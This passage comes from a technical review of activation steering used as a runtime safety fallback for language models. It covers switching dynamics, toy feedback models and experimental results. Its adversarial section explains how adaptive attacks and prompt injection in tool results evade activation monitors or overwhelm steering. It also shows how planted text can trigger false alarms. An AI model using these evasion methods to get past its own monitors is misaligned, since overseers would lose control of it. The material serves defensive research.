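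| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions, unsteered | 73.8% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Harmful actions, steered | 16.7% | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| Collapsed outputs, unsteered | 2.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Collapsed outputs, steered | 28.3% | 13.0% | 14.3% |

On average, harmful actions fell from 86% to 13%, while collapsed outputs, which repeat a phrase at least three times or break off mid-sentence, rose from 2% to 19%. The samples were small, and Qwen's percentages come from only 23 cases, but the averages barely changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

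Collapse is often harmless, because the agent's software ends the run when it can't parse a command. But a broken command can still be valid. If a delete command breaks off partway through a file path, it may delete a whole folder instead of one file.

Part of the safety gain seems to come from disturbing the model in any way. Steering in a random direction reduced harmful actions to 40% on Llama and 30% on Qwen. DeepSeek still chose the best of several candidates in these controls, so this selection probably explains some of the gain too. The right settings differ between models. Editing five numbers instead of ten left Qwen's rate of harmful actions at 4.3% and eliminated its collapses, but raised Llama's rate of harmful actions to 64%.

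The sign of the edit also matters, because a fallback with the wrong sign would be worse than none. Luo and colleagues' method for selecting the ten numbers doesn't determine whether to raise or lower them, so the researchers chose the sign by inspecting a few training cases. When they reversed it at 16 steps where the Llama agent had firmly refused, the agent took a harmful action at all 16.

In one test, an agent working on a harmless task read text containing harmful instructions, and the monitor did not reliably trigger the steering. When the researchers triggered it themselves, harmful actions fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, with no collapses. In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, detection worked but steering with a fixed vector did not. Operators therefore have to test detection and steering separately as well as together.

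### Steering towards a useful answer

To offer more than a block would, *ALTSTEER* aims for a refusal followed by something constructive, such as advice on reporting a software vulnerability instead of a script that exploits it. It combines a refusal vector with an alternative vector, which is the average activation for refusals that explain themselves and suggest a safe option, minus the average for bare refusals. The researchers remove any overlap with the refusal vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, the strengths at token i of an answer are

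refusal: 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative: 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

The refusal vector is therefore stronger at first, at 1.5 against 1.0. By token 128 the strengths are 0.75 and 1.5.

With steering, Llama offered an alternative in 74.6% of its answers to harmful requests, up from 24.5%. But the share of these alternatives that leaked harmful detail also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a share of all answers, leaking alternatives rose from about 2% to 13%, while safe ones rose from 22% to 61%. With the alternative vector alone, 24.9% of the alternatives leaked, so starting with a refusal helps reduce leaks. The leak rates depend on the judge, since GPT-4o-mini flagged about twice as many leaks as GPT-4o. Steering changed little on Qwen 2.5 7B, which already offered an alternative in about 90% of its answers.

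On four benchmarks of harmful requests, ALTSTEER left Llama's refusal rate unchanged or lowered it by about one percentage point. The likely reason is that its gate opens when the prompt's activations already point towards refusal. The gate mostly selects requests that the model would have refused anyway, so ALTSTEER improves the wording of refusals more than it prevents harmful answers.

Having Llama rewrite its own bare refusals, without any steering, matched or beat ALTSTEER on all four benchmarks. This simpler method needed an average of 1.6 model calls per request instead of one.

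### Safe activations and safe text

Several of these methods move an activation into a region that a classifier labels as safe, but the text the model then generates can still be harmful. Tran and colleagues call this the latent–semantic safety gap. For example, BarrierSteer edits layer 20 of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B. The 22 layers after it still process the result, and their attention can bring back information about the harmful request from earlier tokens.

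How a model picks its tokens adds more uncertainty. Suppose steering cuts the probability that an answer opens by complying from 60% to 20%. A model that always picks the most likely opening will now refuse every time, but one that samples its tokens will still comply in one case out of five. The models in the ALTSTEER and Agent MechSuits experiments always picked the most likely token, so the results may overstate how well steering would work in a product that samples.

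Later computation can even undo an edit's effect while the edit is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models ordinary questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability by describing people standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models, and it never restarted without steering. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised the rate to 14.8%. The experiment didn't involve safety steering, but the researchers warn that a model can't distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones and might resist both.

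The text already in the conversation can also override a steering edit. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer, so that the model seems to have started complying. The paper reports that halting the answer when a monitor fired cut attack success to 0% on all seven models. When the researchers steered towards refusal instead, 47.5% of the attacks on a Mistral model and 75% of those on a Llama model still succeeded.

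The vectors meant to reduce over-refusal in the previous section made jailbreaks more successful, and vectors with other purposes can do the same. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised attack success from 4% to 42%. The damage tended to depend on how much a vector overlapped with the model's refusal direction. A fallback that promotes something other than refusal, such as honesty, could therefore also make jailbreaks more successful.

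Removing the harmful part of a steering vector may make it safer. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), steering for sycophancy raised average attack success by 10.6 percentage points. After the researchers removed a direction learned from other vectors, steering still raised attack success by 4.7 points and kept its intended effect.

### Steer, check, then stop

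A second check can catch cases where steering fails. *ARGUS* (2025) protects models that process images and other media from instructions hidden in their input. It detects such an instruction in the early layers, steers the model, and then checks the activations again. If they still indicate that the model is following the hidden instruction, a fixed refusal replaces the answer. This all happens in a single run of the model, so it adds very little computation.

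The final check in ARGUS reads activations, so it can miss an unsafe answer whose activations look safe. A separate classifier that reads the finished text avoids this problem. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) points out that such a classifier is independent of the model, but can judge an answer only after the model has written it. The operator therefore has to hold back the text, or an agent's command, until the check is complete.

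In the previous section's example, the unsteered model would answer 1,000 risky requests unsafely, the monitor catches 95% of them, and steering fixes 80% of those it catches. The monitor misses 50 and steering fails on 190, which leaves 240 unsafe answers. If a text classifier then reads every answer and catches 90% of the unsafe ones, 24 remain. Blocking every flagged request instead of steering leaves 50 unsafe answers without the classifier and 5 with it.

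Blocking is still safer in this example, even with the added check. The figure of 24 depends on the classifier's errors being independent of steering's failures. If the classifier caught only half of the answers that steering failed to fix, 100 unsafe answers would remain.

If a check and a stop back up the steered model, the model doesn't have to be safe by itself. The stop is then the fallback in the Simplex sense, and steering is meant to make stops less frequent. Luo and colleagues advise against using their system alone, and recommend adding isolated environments, limited permissions, checks on commands and human review. An operator whose system can't stop safely, such as one that drives a moving car, can't use a stop as the fallback.

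## What happens when steering switches on and off during an answer

Methods that check at every token whether to steer, such as BRT-Align and BarrierSteer, can stop and restart steering many times in one answer. In machines, frequent switching between two controllers can do damage even if both work well, and control engineers have several ways to prevent it.

### Chattering and its remedies

An air conditioner with a single threshold at 24 °C would start at 24.1, cool the room to 23.9, stop, and soon start again. This repeated switching is called chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes it in safety filters for machines. Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the filter on and off, which makes the control jerky and wears out moving parts. The filters it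 discusses use control barrier functions, which make graded corrections, so chattering can occur even when corrections are graded.

Hysteresis means using a higher threshold to switch on than to switch off. If an air conditioner starts at 25 °C and stops at 23 °C, small temperature fluctuations don't make it switch repeatedly. A minimum time between switches limits how often the system can switch however the temperature changes, but it may keep the system in the wrong mode. A safety system would therefore enforce the minimum only after switching to the fallback, so that it never delays an intervention.

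Blending replaces the switch with a weighted mixture:

command = (1 − σ) × advanced controller + σ × fallback

A blended controller gives the fallback's command a weight σ, which rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the boundary. DSAS mixes steered and unsteered activations with the same formula. Jäger and colleagues warn that blends are hard to prove safe, partly because the two commands can cancel. If a car's advanced controller commands acceleration of 3 m/s² and the fallback commands braking at 5 m/s², the two cancel at σ = 3/8, and the car keeps driving towards a wall at a constant speed.

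*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Simplex design, like CAST, used a latch. After the system switched to the fallback, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it.

### When to hand control back

The Neural Simplex Architecture automatically returns control to the neural network after a fallback. Phan and colleagues use two rules for this, both stricter than reversing the rule that triggered the fallback.

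The simpler rule, a form of hysteresis, was tested on a simulated rover that needs 0.2 m to brake from top speed and keeps a further margin of 0.21 m. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. It brakes, turns in a safe direction and drives on. The network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps.

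Under the other rule, the system simulates what would happen if the network took over now, and hands back control only if the network would not trigger the fallback again within a set number of steps. For an artificial pancreas, whose fallback is to stop delivering insulin, that number was ten.

An unchanged network might soon repeat its mistake, so the system also retrains it while the fallback is in control. The rover's fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the system retrained the network during those takeovers. In 1,000 test runs, the network on its own would have triggered the fallback in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after.

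Steering does not change a language model's weights. When it stops partway through an answer, its effects remain only in the text already generated and the key-value cache.

### A toy model of the feedback loop

Steering changes the tokens the model picks and the keys and values it stores, and both affect what the monitor reads next. If steering works, the score falls and the gate turns steering off. The score then rises again if the prompt still pulls the model towards a harmful answer.

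A toy model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let r be the risk score at one token and r' the score at the next:

without steering: r' = 0.8r + 0.2

with steering: r' = 0.8r + 0.2 − 0.3

The score starts at 1 and would stay there without steering. Constant steering would bring it down to −0.5.

With one threshold at 0.6, the score starts at 1, 0.70, 0.46, 0.57, 0.65 and 0.42, then settles into a repeating cycle of 0.61, 0.39 and 0.51, with steering on for one token in three. If steering instead switches on above 0.6 and off below 0.2, the cycle becomes 0.62, 0.40 and 0.22 with steering, then 0.07, 0.26, 0.41 and 0.53 without it. The table compares these rules with the other remedies once the score has settled.

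| Rule | Tokens steered | Switches per 100 tokens | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold at 0.6 | 1 in 3 | 67 | 0.50 |
| On above 0.6, off below 0.2 | 3 in 7 | 29 | 0.36 |
| On above 0.6, for at least five tokens | 1 in 2 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Strength equal to the score | All, at 0.4 of full strength | 0 | 0.40 |
| Latch | All | 0 | −0.50 |

Hysteresis and a minimum time between switches make steering switch less often, but they don't stop the cycle. The score moves toward 1 while steering is off and toward −0.5 while it is on. Because 1 is above the threshold for turning steering on and −0.5 is below the threshold for turning it off, the score always reaches the next threshold eventually.

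The cycle would end if the risk were temporary. If the pull of the prompt drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the unsteered score settles at 0.5, below the threshold, and one short burst of steering is enough. The ten-token look-ahead rule would then turn steering off as soon as the score falls below 0.6. It never does so when the pull stays at 0.2, because even a score of −0.5 climbs back above 0.6 after six unsteered tokens. An operator could approximate this rule by generating ten unsteered tokens in the background and scoring them, but this would take extra computation, and the real continuation might differ.

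A latch also ends the cycle, but a single false alarm then leaves steering on for the rest of a harmless answer. In the earlier example, where each token of a 500-token answer has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a latch would steer 21% of harmless tokens on average, compared with 0.1% without the latch. If the same number of false alarms came in runs of 20 tokens, the latch would steer about 1%.

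Graded steering doesn't cycle here, but it leaves the score at 0.4. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) explains that controllers typically leave a lasting error like this when they respond only in proportion to the current error, as several common steering methods do. The paper's remedy is to respond to accumulated error as well, but it does this from layer to layer, so it doesn't address the loop between tokens.

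A graded rule can also overcorrect. If the strength rises k times as fast as the score, each deviation from the settling point is 0.8 − 0.3k times the previous one. Above k ≈ 2.7, this factor is negative and the score overshoots the settling point at every token. Above k = 6, the swings grow until the strength reaches its limits, and graded steering then switches back and forth as a gate does.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a linear model of the same form to design a gate called CLABS. The gate measures how far each token's activation falls short of a target for the desired behaviour. It then steers at random, with a probability that rises with the current shortfall and with an average over roughly the last five tokens. They prove that the average shortfall settles if the gate does not react too strongly. With the toy model's numbers, one of their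 conditions is the same limit of k ≈ 2.7. The proof covers the linear model, and they don't claim it holds for real text generation.

The memory in CLABS is meant to make steering respond to lasting drift rather than brief dips. Its effect is modest under the paper's formulas and settings. A constant shortfall raises the steering probability only about 17% more than one that alternates in sign from token to token.

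### Does switching itself damage the text?

Experiments with random steering offer indirect evidence. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) decided at random whether to steer each token. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction of constant steering.

The CLABS study tested random steering and its own gate on everyday AlpacaEval instructions, using a toxicity vector on Gemma 2 2B. Higher perplexity means less fluent text. For random steering, the expected number of switches can be calculated from the share of tokens steered.

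| Tokens steered | Switches per 100 tokens, random | Perplexity, random | Perplexity, CLABS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 32 | 25.6 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 32 | 39.9 | 26.5 |
| All | 0 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

The amount of steering seems to affect fluency more than the number of switches does. With random steering, switches are most frequent when half the tokens are steered, but perplexity keeps rising as the share grows beyond that. Steering 20% and 80% of tokens produces the same number of switches, yet the text is much less fluent at 80%. It also matters which tokens a gate picks, since CLABS did far less damage than random steering at the same share.

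This may not carry over to refusal. If steering switches off partway through a refusal and the model then complies, its sentences could be fluent but contradict each other, and perplexity might not reflect the contradiction. The researchers also kept the length of each activation constant and penalised repeated words, which probably reduced the effects of both steering and switching.

### Steering that starts too late

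A monitor that reads the answer may fire only after the model has written something false or unsafe. Those words are then part of the context, and the model tends to continue in line with them.

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents FASB, a method that steers Llama 2 7B towards truthful answers. After each token, classifiers on 24 of the model's attention heads estimate the probability that the answer has gone wrong. If the average estimate exceeds a threshold, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering on, at a strength proportional to that average. It then stops checking and keeps steering until the answer ends, so steering cannot switch on and off repeatedly.

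The method was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No steering | 66.5% |
| Same strength for every answer | 76.1% |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6% |
| FASB without going back | 62.1% |
| FASB, going back ten tokens | 80.6% |
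| Going back to the start of the answer | 81.6% |
| Finishing the answer, then judging and rewriting it | 82.0% |

Without going back, the score fell more than four points from 66.5%, so switching steering on in the middle of an answer probably made some answers worse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after detection comes too late, but lateness alone would have left the score about the same. The drop is stronger evidence of harm from switching than the perplexity figures, though it comes from one model and one test. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, steering without going back still scored slightly better than no steering.

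Raising the threshold delays the alarm. At a threshold of 0.4, 304 of 407 alarms came within the first ten tokens. At 0.6, 222 of 352 came between the 20th and 50th tokens, and the score dropped to 63.3%, even with backtracking. Backtracking deletes only the last ten tokens, so earlier mistakes stay in the answer. The higher threshold also makes FASB steer more strongly when it intervenes, which may explain part of the drop.

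Going back adds only ten tokens of work to each steered answer, whereas finishing the answer first roughly doubles the work. The operator has to hold back the newest ten tokens, because FASB can't delete what a user has already read. It also can't undo an email that an agent has already sent.

### Keys and values from before the switch

The cache creates a similar problem even if no harmful words have appeared. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and steering starts after the model has written 50 more. Ten tokens later, the cache holds steered keys and values for 10 tokens and unsteered ones for 250. Attention weighs tokens unequally, so these counts don't measure influence, but most of what the model can attend to still comes from before the switch. This is a likely reason Herbster and colleagues got a much smaller gain in honesty when they steered the answer but not the prompt.

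Steered keys and values remain in the cache after steering stops, which can be useful. Steering a random half of the tokens reduced toxicity almost as much as steering all of them, so the effect very likely carried over to the other half through the cache, the text or both. But after a false alarm, this carry-over means that switching steering off doesn't fully undo its effect. If the operator reuses the cache for the user's next message, traces of the steering can reach the next answer too.

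Rereading the conversation in the new mode, as Luo and colleagues' agents do, removes the mixture of steered and unsteered processing, but it would be slow if steering switched on and off often. It therefore suits systems that use a latch, which keeps steering on once triggered, or that require a long minimum time between switches.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* argues that continuous steering takes a lot of compute and can make generation unstable, so it changes the stored keys and values once instead. If a gate triggered such an edit, the edit would act much like a latch, because the change would stay in the cache after the gate switched off unless the operator restored the original values from a saved copy.

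### Monitors that read steered activations

Developers usually train a monitor on unsteered activations, but once steering starts, the monitor may have to read steered ones. The two-dimensional monitor from the first section has weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 4, so adding the refusal vector (3, 1) raises its score by 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The harmless request (0, −2) normally scores 2. If a false alarm turns steering on and the monitor reads the steered activation, the score becomes 7, which is above the threshold and keeps steering on.

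Subtracting the same vector, to move activations away from harmful ones, instead lowers the score of the harmful request (3, 0) from 6 to 1, so the gate closes at once, before the model has written anything safer. The same monitor can therefore produce an accidental latch or chattering, depending on the direction of the edit.

The monitor's layer also determines how the edit affects its readings. The gates in *Right Token, Right Time* read the activation just before the edit, at the only steered layer. The edit can't directly change activations in earlier layers, so it affects the gates' later readings only through the tokens that the model picks. With a monitor at a later layer, the edit also affects readings directly and through the cache.

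DSAS trains the classifier at each layer on unsteered activations, but when steering is on, a classifier may receive activations that earlier layers have already steered. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* acknowledges this mismatch and argues that if earlier layers have already pushed an activation towards safety, the next classifier gives it a lower score, which reduces the steering at that layer. The paper adds that all its reported results come from models with steering on, so they include any harm the mismatch does.

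The first reply assumes that a low score still means safe text after an edit, which the latent–semantic safety gap makes doubtful. The second reply is sound for the tasks they tested.

Another version of DSAS trains the classifiers and the edits together, so each layer learns from activations that earlier layers have already steered. This requires a penalty for changing harmless text, because otherwise the classifiers learn to steer everything at nearly full strength. Because the training uses existing sentences, it accounts for how one layer's edit affects the next layer, but not for how steering affects the tokens the model writes afterward.

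Eshraghi and colleagues partly address this by setting each gate's threshold with steering on. A threshold set on unsteered text would have steered too few tokens. In the toy model, the monitor flags every token of an unsteered answer but only a third of them once steering is active. With their procedure, the share of tokens steered on new prompts stayed within four percentage points of the target, though this doesn't ensure that the gate fires on the right tokens.

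### Several gates at once

Gates that detect the same risk can steer too strongly when they switch on together. If two gates in the toy model share the 0.6 threshold and each subtracts 0.3, the score falls from 0.63 to 0.11 in one step and takes four unsteered tokens to recover. Each gate might have seemed well tuned when its developer tested it alone.

Gates with different purposes can conflict, as CAST's rules do when one adds refusal and another removes it. A request for a legal opinion about hate speech might match both rules. If the two edits add and subtract the same vector at the same strength, they cancel, and the model answers as if it were unsteered. CAST resolves the conflict once per prompt, but with gates that decide at every token, the stronger edit could change in the middle of a sentence.

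An operator can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the gates, so that a rule that adds refusal always overrides one that removes it. Ranking doesn't help when several edits are compatible but too strong when combined.

### How to measure chattering

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often a steering gate switches within an answer. Eshraghi and colleagues report the share of tokens steered, but 50% could mean one long steered block or a switch at every token.

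Researchers could measure switching by running an open model with a token-level gate, recording the monitor's score and the gate's state at every token, and counting the switches. The prompts should include harmless, clearly harmful and borderline requests, because chattering is most likely near the threshold. Scores also fluctuate without steering, so the researchers would need to count threshold crossings in unsteered answers to the same prompts. Any extra crossings in the steered answers would suggest that the feedback loop causes them.

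To find out whether switching does harm, researchers could compare answers in which the gate switches freely with answers that have the same number of steered tokens, at the same strength, in one block. They should also test hysteresis, a minimum time between switches, a latch and graded steering. A separate classifier or human readers would have to judge the complete answers, and readers should also check for contradictions just after each switch.

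Researchers could replace the toy model's made-up numbers with estimates by steering randomly chosen tokens and recording each score. The scores would show how much of the score carries over to the next token and how much steering lowers it. Researchers could then predict how often a given gate will switch and compare the prediction with the observed count.

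## What an adversary can do to a steering switch

Missed detections, failed corrections and chattering can all happen by accident. An adversary can search for the inputs that cause them and use those inputs repeatedly, so a failure that is rare in ordinary traffic can become the usual result of an attack.

The comparison with aircraft fails when there is an adversary, because terrain and wind don't adapt to errors in Auto GCAS's map or to the monitor's blind spots. If a collision monitor misses one dangerous dive in a thousand during realistic tests, engineers can expect a similar rate in service. The same test result for a language model's monitor doesn't predict its miss rate under attack, because an adversary who finds a harmful request that it misses can send that request repeatedly.

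Planning for the worst case, as engineers do with wind, doesn't solve this problem because nobody knows how to set useful bounds on what a person might type.

### Escaping the monitor or surviving the correction

Let e be the chance that a harmful request escapes the monitor, and s the chance that steering works once the monitor triggers it. If the unsteered model would always comply, the request succeeds with probability

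e + (1 − e)(1 − s)

If the switch misses 5% of harmful requests (e = 0.05) and steering works on 90% of those it catches (s = 0.9), 14.5% of harmful requests succeed. If an adversary raises e to 0.8, 82% succeed, even though the steering works as well as before. Steering perfectly or blocking every request the switch catches would only reduce this to 80%.

Uniform steering has no gate to evade, so a harmful request succeeds with probability 1 − s, or 10% in this example. But an operator who steers every answer usually has to steer more gently. If that lowers s to 0.4, 60% of harmful requests succeed. Gated steering with s still at 0.9 lets fewer through as long as e stays below about 0.56.

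An adversary can also attack s by looking for requests on which the correction fails. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, added a refusal vector to Mistral 7B. This cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 96% to 15% but raised that of role-play jailbreaks from 63.5% to 78%, so an adversary would choose role-play. The monitor had fired on every harmful prompt, so steering all the time gave the same results.

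### When the monitor and the correction fail together

Some designs use the same direction to detect risk and to correct it, so an input that scores as safe also receives little correction. The two-dimensional monitor, with weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 4, gives the harmful request (3, 0) a score of 6. If an adversary rewords the request so that its activation becomes (3, 5), the score drops to 1 and the gate stays closed.

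Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would open the gate, but a correction proportional to the score would still be only a sixth as strong as for the original request. A fixed vector would act at full strength once the gate opened.

Goyal and Daumé found that real jailbreaks have a similar effect on activations. A monitor that relies on the difference between harmful and harmless requests may then miss the attack, and a correction scaled by that difference may be too weak.

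*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* argues more generally that a gate comparing activations at one layer with a harmless reference can't detect an attack whose activations lie within that reference, and that checking every token doesn't help while they stay there. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show how easily an adversary can find an input that stays within the reference and still produces a harmful answer. The paper's experiments can't settle that question, because its author reported in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the results unsupported, including those comparing halting with steering.

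### BarrierSteer under an adaptive attack

BarrierSteer uses the same learned barrier to decide when to steer and in which direction, so a failure in the barrier can affect both decisions. Tran and colleagues tested it on the kinds of attack it was trained on and on an adaptive attack optimised against the defended model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Known attacks, undefended | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
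| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |

The adaptive attack is also stronger against undefended models, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the gap between the second and fourth columns of results. On Llama, BarrierSteer still stopped 98% of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but on Gemma it stopped only 24%. Results on the known attacks didn't reveal this weakness, since Gemma had the best score on them. Gemma's adaptive result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

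Increasing the steering strength β helped on Qwen2, at a high price:

| β on Qwen2 1.5B | Adaptive attack success | MMLU | Over-refusal on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 55.7% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 50.2% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 45.9% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 37.8% | 77% |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the strongest setting removed more than half of the model's margin over chance. It also made the model refuse about three in four harmless questions.

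On Gemma, between 53% and 73% of adaptive attacks succeeded at every strength from 0.001 to 1.0. Based on the formula, the difference between the two models may come from the monitor. On Qwen2, it probably caught many attacks that the weaker correction failed to stop, so a higher β raised s. On Gemma, many attacks probably escaped the monitor and never triggered the correction, so making it stronger couldn't stop them. Later layers may also have undone the edit, which the experiment can't rule out.

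The results in the first table also depend on β. The figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match runs at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, adaptive attacks on these models succeeded 73%, 61% and 19% of the time, respectively.

Steering all the time was not reliably better. Directional ablation, which needs no monitor, cut adaptive attack success on Gemma to 32%, but it also lowered the GSM8K score from 74% to 50%. It made almost no difference on Qwen2, and more attacks succeeded with it than without it on Ministral and Llama.

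### Attacks on the gate

Bosco and Srinivasan separated the monitor's weakness from the correction's. They optimised attack text for each of 100 harmful requests to Mistral 7B, once against the plain model and once against the model with steering always on. They repeated this with three random seeds and used a separate model, ShieldGemma, to judge the answers.

Attacks with text optimised against the plain model succeeded 17.7% of the time without a defence and 3.7% of the time with gated steering. Attacks with text optimised against the steering succeeded 15.3% of the time despite the gate, so gated steering lost most of its benefit. Only 2.3% succeeded when the researchers left the same steering on permanently. The correction still worked, but the attack text had lowered the monitor's scores, so the gate steered fewer layers.

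The permanent version is not a practical replacement, because it refused 69% of harmless prompts, compared with 11% for the gated one. The exact success rate against the gate is uncertain. A second judge put it at 44% in one run, but the researchers attribute this figure to the judge reacting to answers that open agreeably and then refuse.

The same kind of attack failed on Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that doesn't use attention. The monitor fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and 1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15% without the gate. These answers were only 64 tokens long. In a separate test with a simpler jailbreak and 256-token answers, the researchers found no steering strength that both stopped the attack and kept the text coherent.

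Researchers have evaded activation monitors by crafting inputs and by training models to evade them. In one such test on Falcon-Mamba, the monitor's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 100% to zero, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95%. With e at 1, these prompts never trigger the steering, so its quality no longer matters.

### Steering without a gate to evade

An operator can avoid this weakness by steering all text from an untrusted source. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) does this for agents that read web pages, emails and other tool results, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. It subtracts a vector from every tool-result token as the model reads it. It doesn't directly steer the user's request or the answer, which limits the damage from keeping steering always on.

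In the main test, an automated attacker rewrote its hidden instructions up to six times against the defended agent. CounterSteer reduced the attacker's success from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. PromptGuard-2, a classifier used to filter out suspicious text, had reduced the success of a fixed set of attacks on gpt-oss-20b from 48% to 21%, but it was barely better than no defence against the adaptive attacker.

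But a gate does not always do worse. AGRI, which uses an activation monitor to decide when to insert a warning into the model's reasoning, held the adaptive attacker to a 14.3% success rate on gpt-oss-20b. It preserved 78% of the agent's performance on harmless tasks, compared with 91% for CounterSteer. AGRI's weak point was often s rather than e, because the model often carried out the attack despite the warning after the monitor had fired.

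CounterSteer's fixed strength, s, is also too low to stop some attacks. The hardest attacks to stop left the agent's action legitimate but changed a detail, such as the recipient of a payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of such an attack on each of 18 cases. A single attempt succeeded 30% of the time, but at least one wording worked in 13 cases. Without the defence, a single attempt succeeded 71% of the time, and at least one wording worked in all 18 cases.

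Knowing the exact vector helped attackers less. When Russinovich used the vector to optimise attacks meant to make the agent take a new action, only 2 of 52 succeeded. An always-on edit can therefore keep working after its details become public, at least against this kind of attack.

### Provoking false alarms

An adversary may instead want to trigger the monitor. If the assistant refuses whenever the monitor is triggered, a sentence planted in a shared document could stop it from summarising the document for anyone.

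Monitors can be easy to trigger in this way. Bosco and Srinivasan put harmless questions inside text typical of jailbreaks. A monitor trained without such examples fired on 78% of these questions in Falcon-Mamba and on all of them in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding harmless examples with jailbreak text to the training data reduced the rate to zero in all three models, and the monitors still caught every harmful request with such text. In Zamba2, a hybrid model, retraining worked at one of the two places they attached a monitor. At the other, the monitor still fired on every harmless question with jailbreak text.

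The agent tests show how much service an attacker can disrupt. PromptGuard-2 did not reduce gpt-oss-20b's performance on harmless tasks when there was no attack. When tool results contained hidden instructions, the agent completed 31% of its tasks with the filter and 55% with no defence. The filter deleted the whole message that contained the instructions, including the data the user needed. With CounterSteer, which leaves the message in place, the agent completed 72%.

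An attacker gains less from a false alarm if the steered answer is still useful. Always-on steering has no alarm to trigger, but its side effects reach every harmless answer. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, an attacker could also raise the operator's computing costs by repeatedly triggering the first monitor, since each alarm runs a second classifier that uses more compute. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks makes false alarms easier to provoke.

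### Defending the gate

Using separate features for the monitor and the correction makes them less likely to fail together. Bosco and Srinivasan use a trained classifier to detect harm and a difference-of-means vector to correct it, which may be why their correction still worked after the attack weakened the monitor. But the correction can't help if the monitor doesn't trigger it, so an operator also needs another way to turn it on.

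A second monitor could catch attacks that the first misses. If each monitor misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attacks evade both. But an adversary can search for inputs that evade both. If half the attacks that evade the first monitor also evade the second, 2.5% get through. The monitors' false alarms also add up, as they do in CAST's combined rules.

Tran and colleagues tested a combination of this kind on Qwen2 1.5B, with one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. They did not use an adaptive attack. They also set β to 1.0, the strength at which the same model refused 77% of harmless XSTest questions in the earlier experiment.

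Retraining on discovered failures closes known gaps. After attacks evaded the monitor on Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan changed how it combines its scores for individual tokens. The revised monitor caught all of those attacks, and a new attack aimed at it also failed. This is good evidence that it resists one method of attack. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not carry over to new ones, and BarrierSteer's results on Gemma are an example.

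A mild constant correction beneath the gate gives some protection when the monitor misses an attack. If it stops a fraction m of the attacks that escape, the success probability becomes

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)

With s = 0.9 and m = 0.3, the constant correction reduces this from 82% to 58% when e = 0.8, but only from 14.5% to 13% when e = 0.05, so it matters most when the monitor is failing. The correction should not depend on the monitor's score, because the same disguise could then switch off both.

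The effect of a mild edit depends on the model. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests of a simple jailbreak, steering Mistral at half the chosen strength reduced attack success only from 97% to 88%, while full strength reduced it to 15%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the chosen strength cut attack success from 26% to 7%. None of these experiments combined a mild constant edit with a stronger gated one.

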